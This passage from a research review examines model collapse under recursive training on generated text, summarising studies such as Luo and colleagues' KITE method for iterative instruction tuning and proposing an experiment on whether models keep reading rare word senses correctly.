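Keisha and colleagues conclude that the timing of collapse depends on the instruction format, possibly because recursive training corrupts how a model uses solved examples. But the difference is small. Accuracy in this test never rises above about 35% in their plot, and guessing would give 25%. With 100 questions, chance typically moves the score by four or five percentage points, which could easily shift the apparent point of collapse by a generation.

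Solved examples may also have done worst because the training blocks were only 64 tokens long, much shorter than a prompt with three solved questions. Repeated training on short blocks might make a model worse at using long prompts, whether a human or a model wrote the text.

The experiment also has no run with human text alone. Fine-tuning an instruction-following model on plain encyclopedia text, which contains no requests, might weaken its ability to follow instructions even if people wrote all of it. The comparison between runs with 25%, 50% and 100% generated text supports the view that generated text makes the decline worse, but we can't tell how much the model would have declined without it.

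In a further run, Keisha and colleagues restricted the training text to world religions and tested the model on that subject. Accuracy fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points for the general text. Over 14 generations, that is a loss of less than one point instead of about 12. A model may therefore keep what its training text still covers, although this result does not show how it would handle requests on other subjects.

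### When accumulated instruction data helps

The experiments with stories and encyclopedia text contained no generated instructions. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write new tasks for themselves. The researchers used five instruction-following models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and started each from a set of human-written questions. In every round, the current model wrote new questions, and the researchers added 500 of them to the training set. A stronger outside model, GPT-5-mini, checked the answers. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the data collected so far, including the human-written questions.

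The next table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and reasoning after five rounds. Self-Instruct is an established method that prompts a model to write new tasks from a few examples. KITE is the researchers' own method. The "human data" column gives results for models trained only on the original human questions.

| Model | Before training | Human data | Human data plus Self-Instruct | Human data plus KITE |
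|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

Adding plain self-generated questions left every model slightly better than it started, but worse than if it had trained on the human questions alone. All the methods kept the same human data, so the generated questions must have taken away some of its benefit.

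Luo and colleagues looked for the reason by estimating which skills a model had mastered. They used a language model to label each question with the skills it required, then inferred the weak skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On school arithmetic problems, training on accumulated generated data made Llama-3-8B better at some skills it had already mastered, such as handling money, and worse at some it had not, such as algebra and scheduling. They call this a polarization of competence. They treat the skill estimates as a rough guide because no expert checked the language model's labels.

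KITE tries to counter this by asking the model to write questions about its weak skills and by changing the sampling so that less probable tokens appear more often. It multiplies each token's probability by the token's rank to the power of 0.75, where the most probable token has rank 1, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A 90/10 split between two tokens becomes about 84/16, which works against the narrowing that low temperature causes.

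The program then chooses 500 training questions from 2,000 candidates. The model writes ten answers to each candidate, and the program measures how much the plausible answers differ in meaning. It discards the 20% of questions with the least disagreement, which are usually too easy or produce the same mistake every time, and the 20% with the most, which may be too hard for the model. It chooses the 500 from the rest.

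Targeting the weak skills made the most difference. Llama-3-8B averaged 45.2% with the full method, 44.9% without the altered sampling, and 43.2% without the targeting, which was slightly below its score before training. In a longer run, Llama-3.2-3B kept improving for nine rounds, although the gains became smaller.

KITE's gains over human data alone are modest, about 0.7 to 1 percentage points. Luo and colleagues regard the gains on school arithmetic as the most reliable and claim no significant gain on the hardest science questions. They argue that the outside model can't be the reason for KITE's success, because it checked the answers for Self-Instruct too. This is a good argument about why the methods differ, but the outside model may have kept all of them from getting worse. The results therefore don't show that a model could improve by writing and checking everything itself.

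Other work also suggests that training on self-generated data need not harm a model. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Amin and colleagues, which found that even weak data can support continued improvement if developers curate it properly. They also cite a 2026 study by Roe and colleagues, in which repeated fine-tuning on a model's own outputs mostly left its behavioural traits stable instead of amplifying them. But the model that judged its own checklist responses became worse at following instructions when its judgements grew too lenient. How well the responses are checked seems to matter at least as much as who wrote the instructions.

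Improved accuracy is some evidence against widespread misreading, because a model can't reliably solve a word problem if it takes "fewer" to mean "more". But the benchmarks mostly use common words in their ordinary senses. Luo and colleagues also left law, business and philosophy out of the one benchmark that covers many academic subjects, and in those fields a familiar word often has a special meaning, such as "consideration" in a contract. So although models can get better at solving problems while they train on their own questions, we don't know from these results whether the same models would still understand a request from a lawyer or a British office worker.

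### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here follows large models over several generations and tests whether they still understand words as people do. The largest models in these chains have eight billion parameters, and the tests measure average performance. A direct test would need requests whose correct interpretation depends on a rare sense of a word.

Researchers could collect these requests from people and ask other people to interpret them. They should record how many readers choose each interpretation, because a request that divides readers 69 to 31 has no single correct reading. Each request would also need an unambiguously worded version and a matching request that uses the same word in its common sense, so that a model couldn't score well by always choosing the unusual meaning.

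Each generation would first choose between two paraphrases of a request, then carry the request out. If it failed on the ambiguous version but succeeded on the plain one, that would suggest misreading, while failing on both would suggest non-compliance. The researchers could let the model ask a question before acting and compare how often it asked with how much people disagreed. People would also read the model's replies and say what they thought it had done.

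A test would need to compare several chains that begin with the same model and get the same amount of training. One chain would use only human text. In the others, the model would write either the responses alone or both the requests and the responses, with and without an outside check. Comparing the chains would show whether human-written requests help the model keep understanding human instructions even as its own writing drifts.

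Such a test needn't be very large. With 500 requests that depend on rare senses, a fall in human-like readings from 69% to 59% would be more than three times the usual chance variation. An ordinary benchmark with two such requests in every 1,000 would need about 250,000 requests to include 500 of them.
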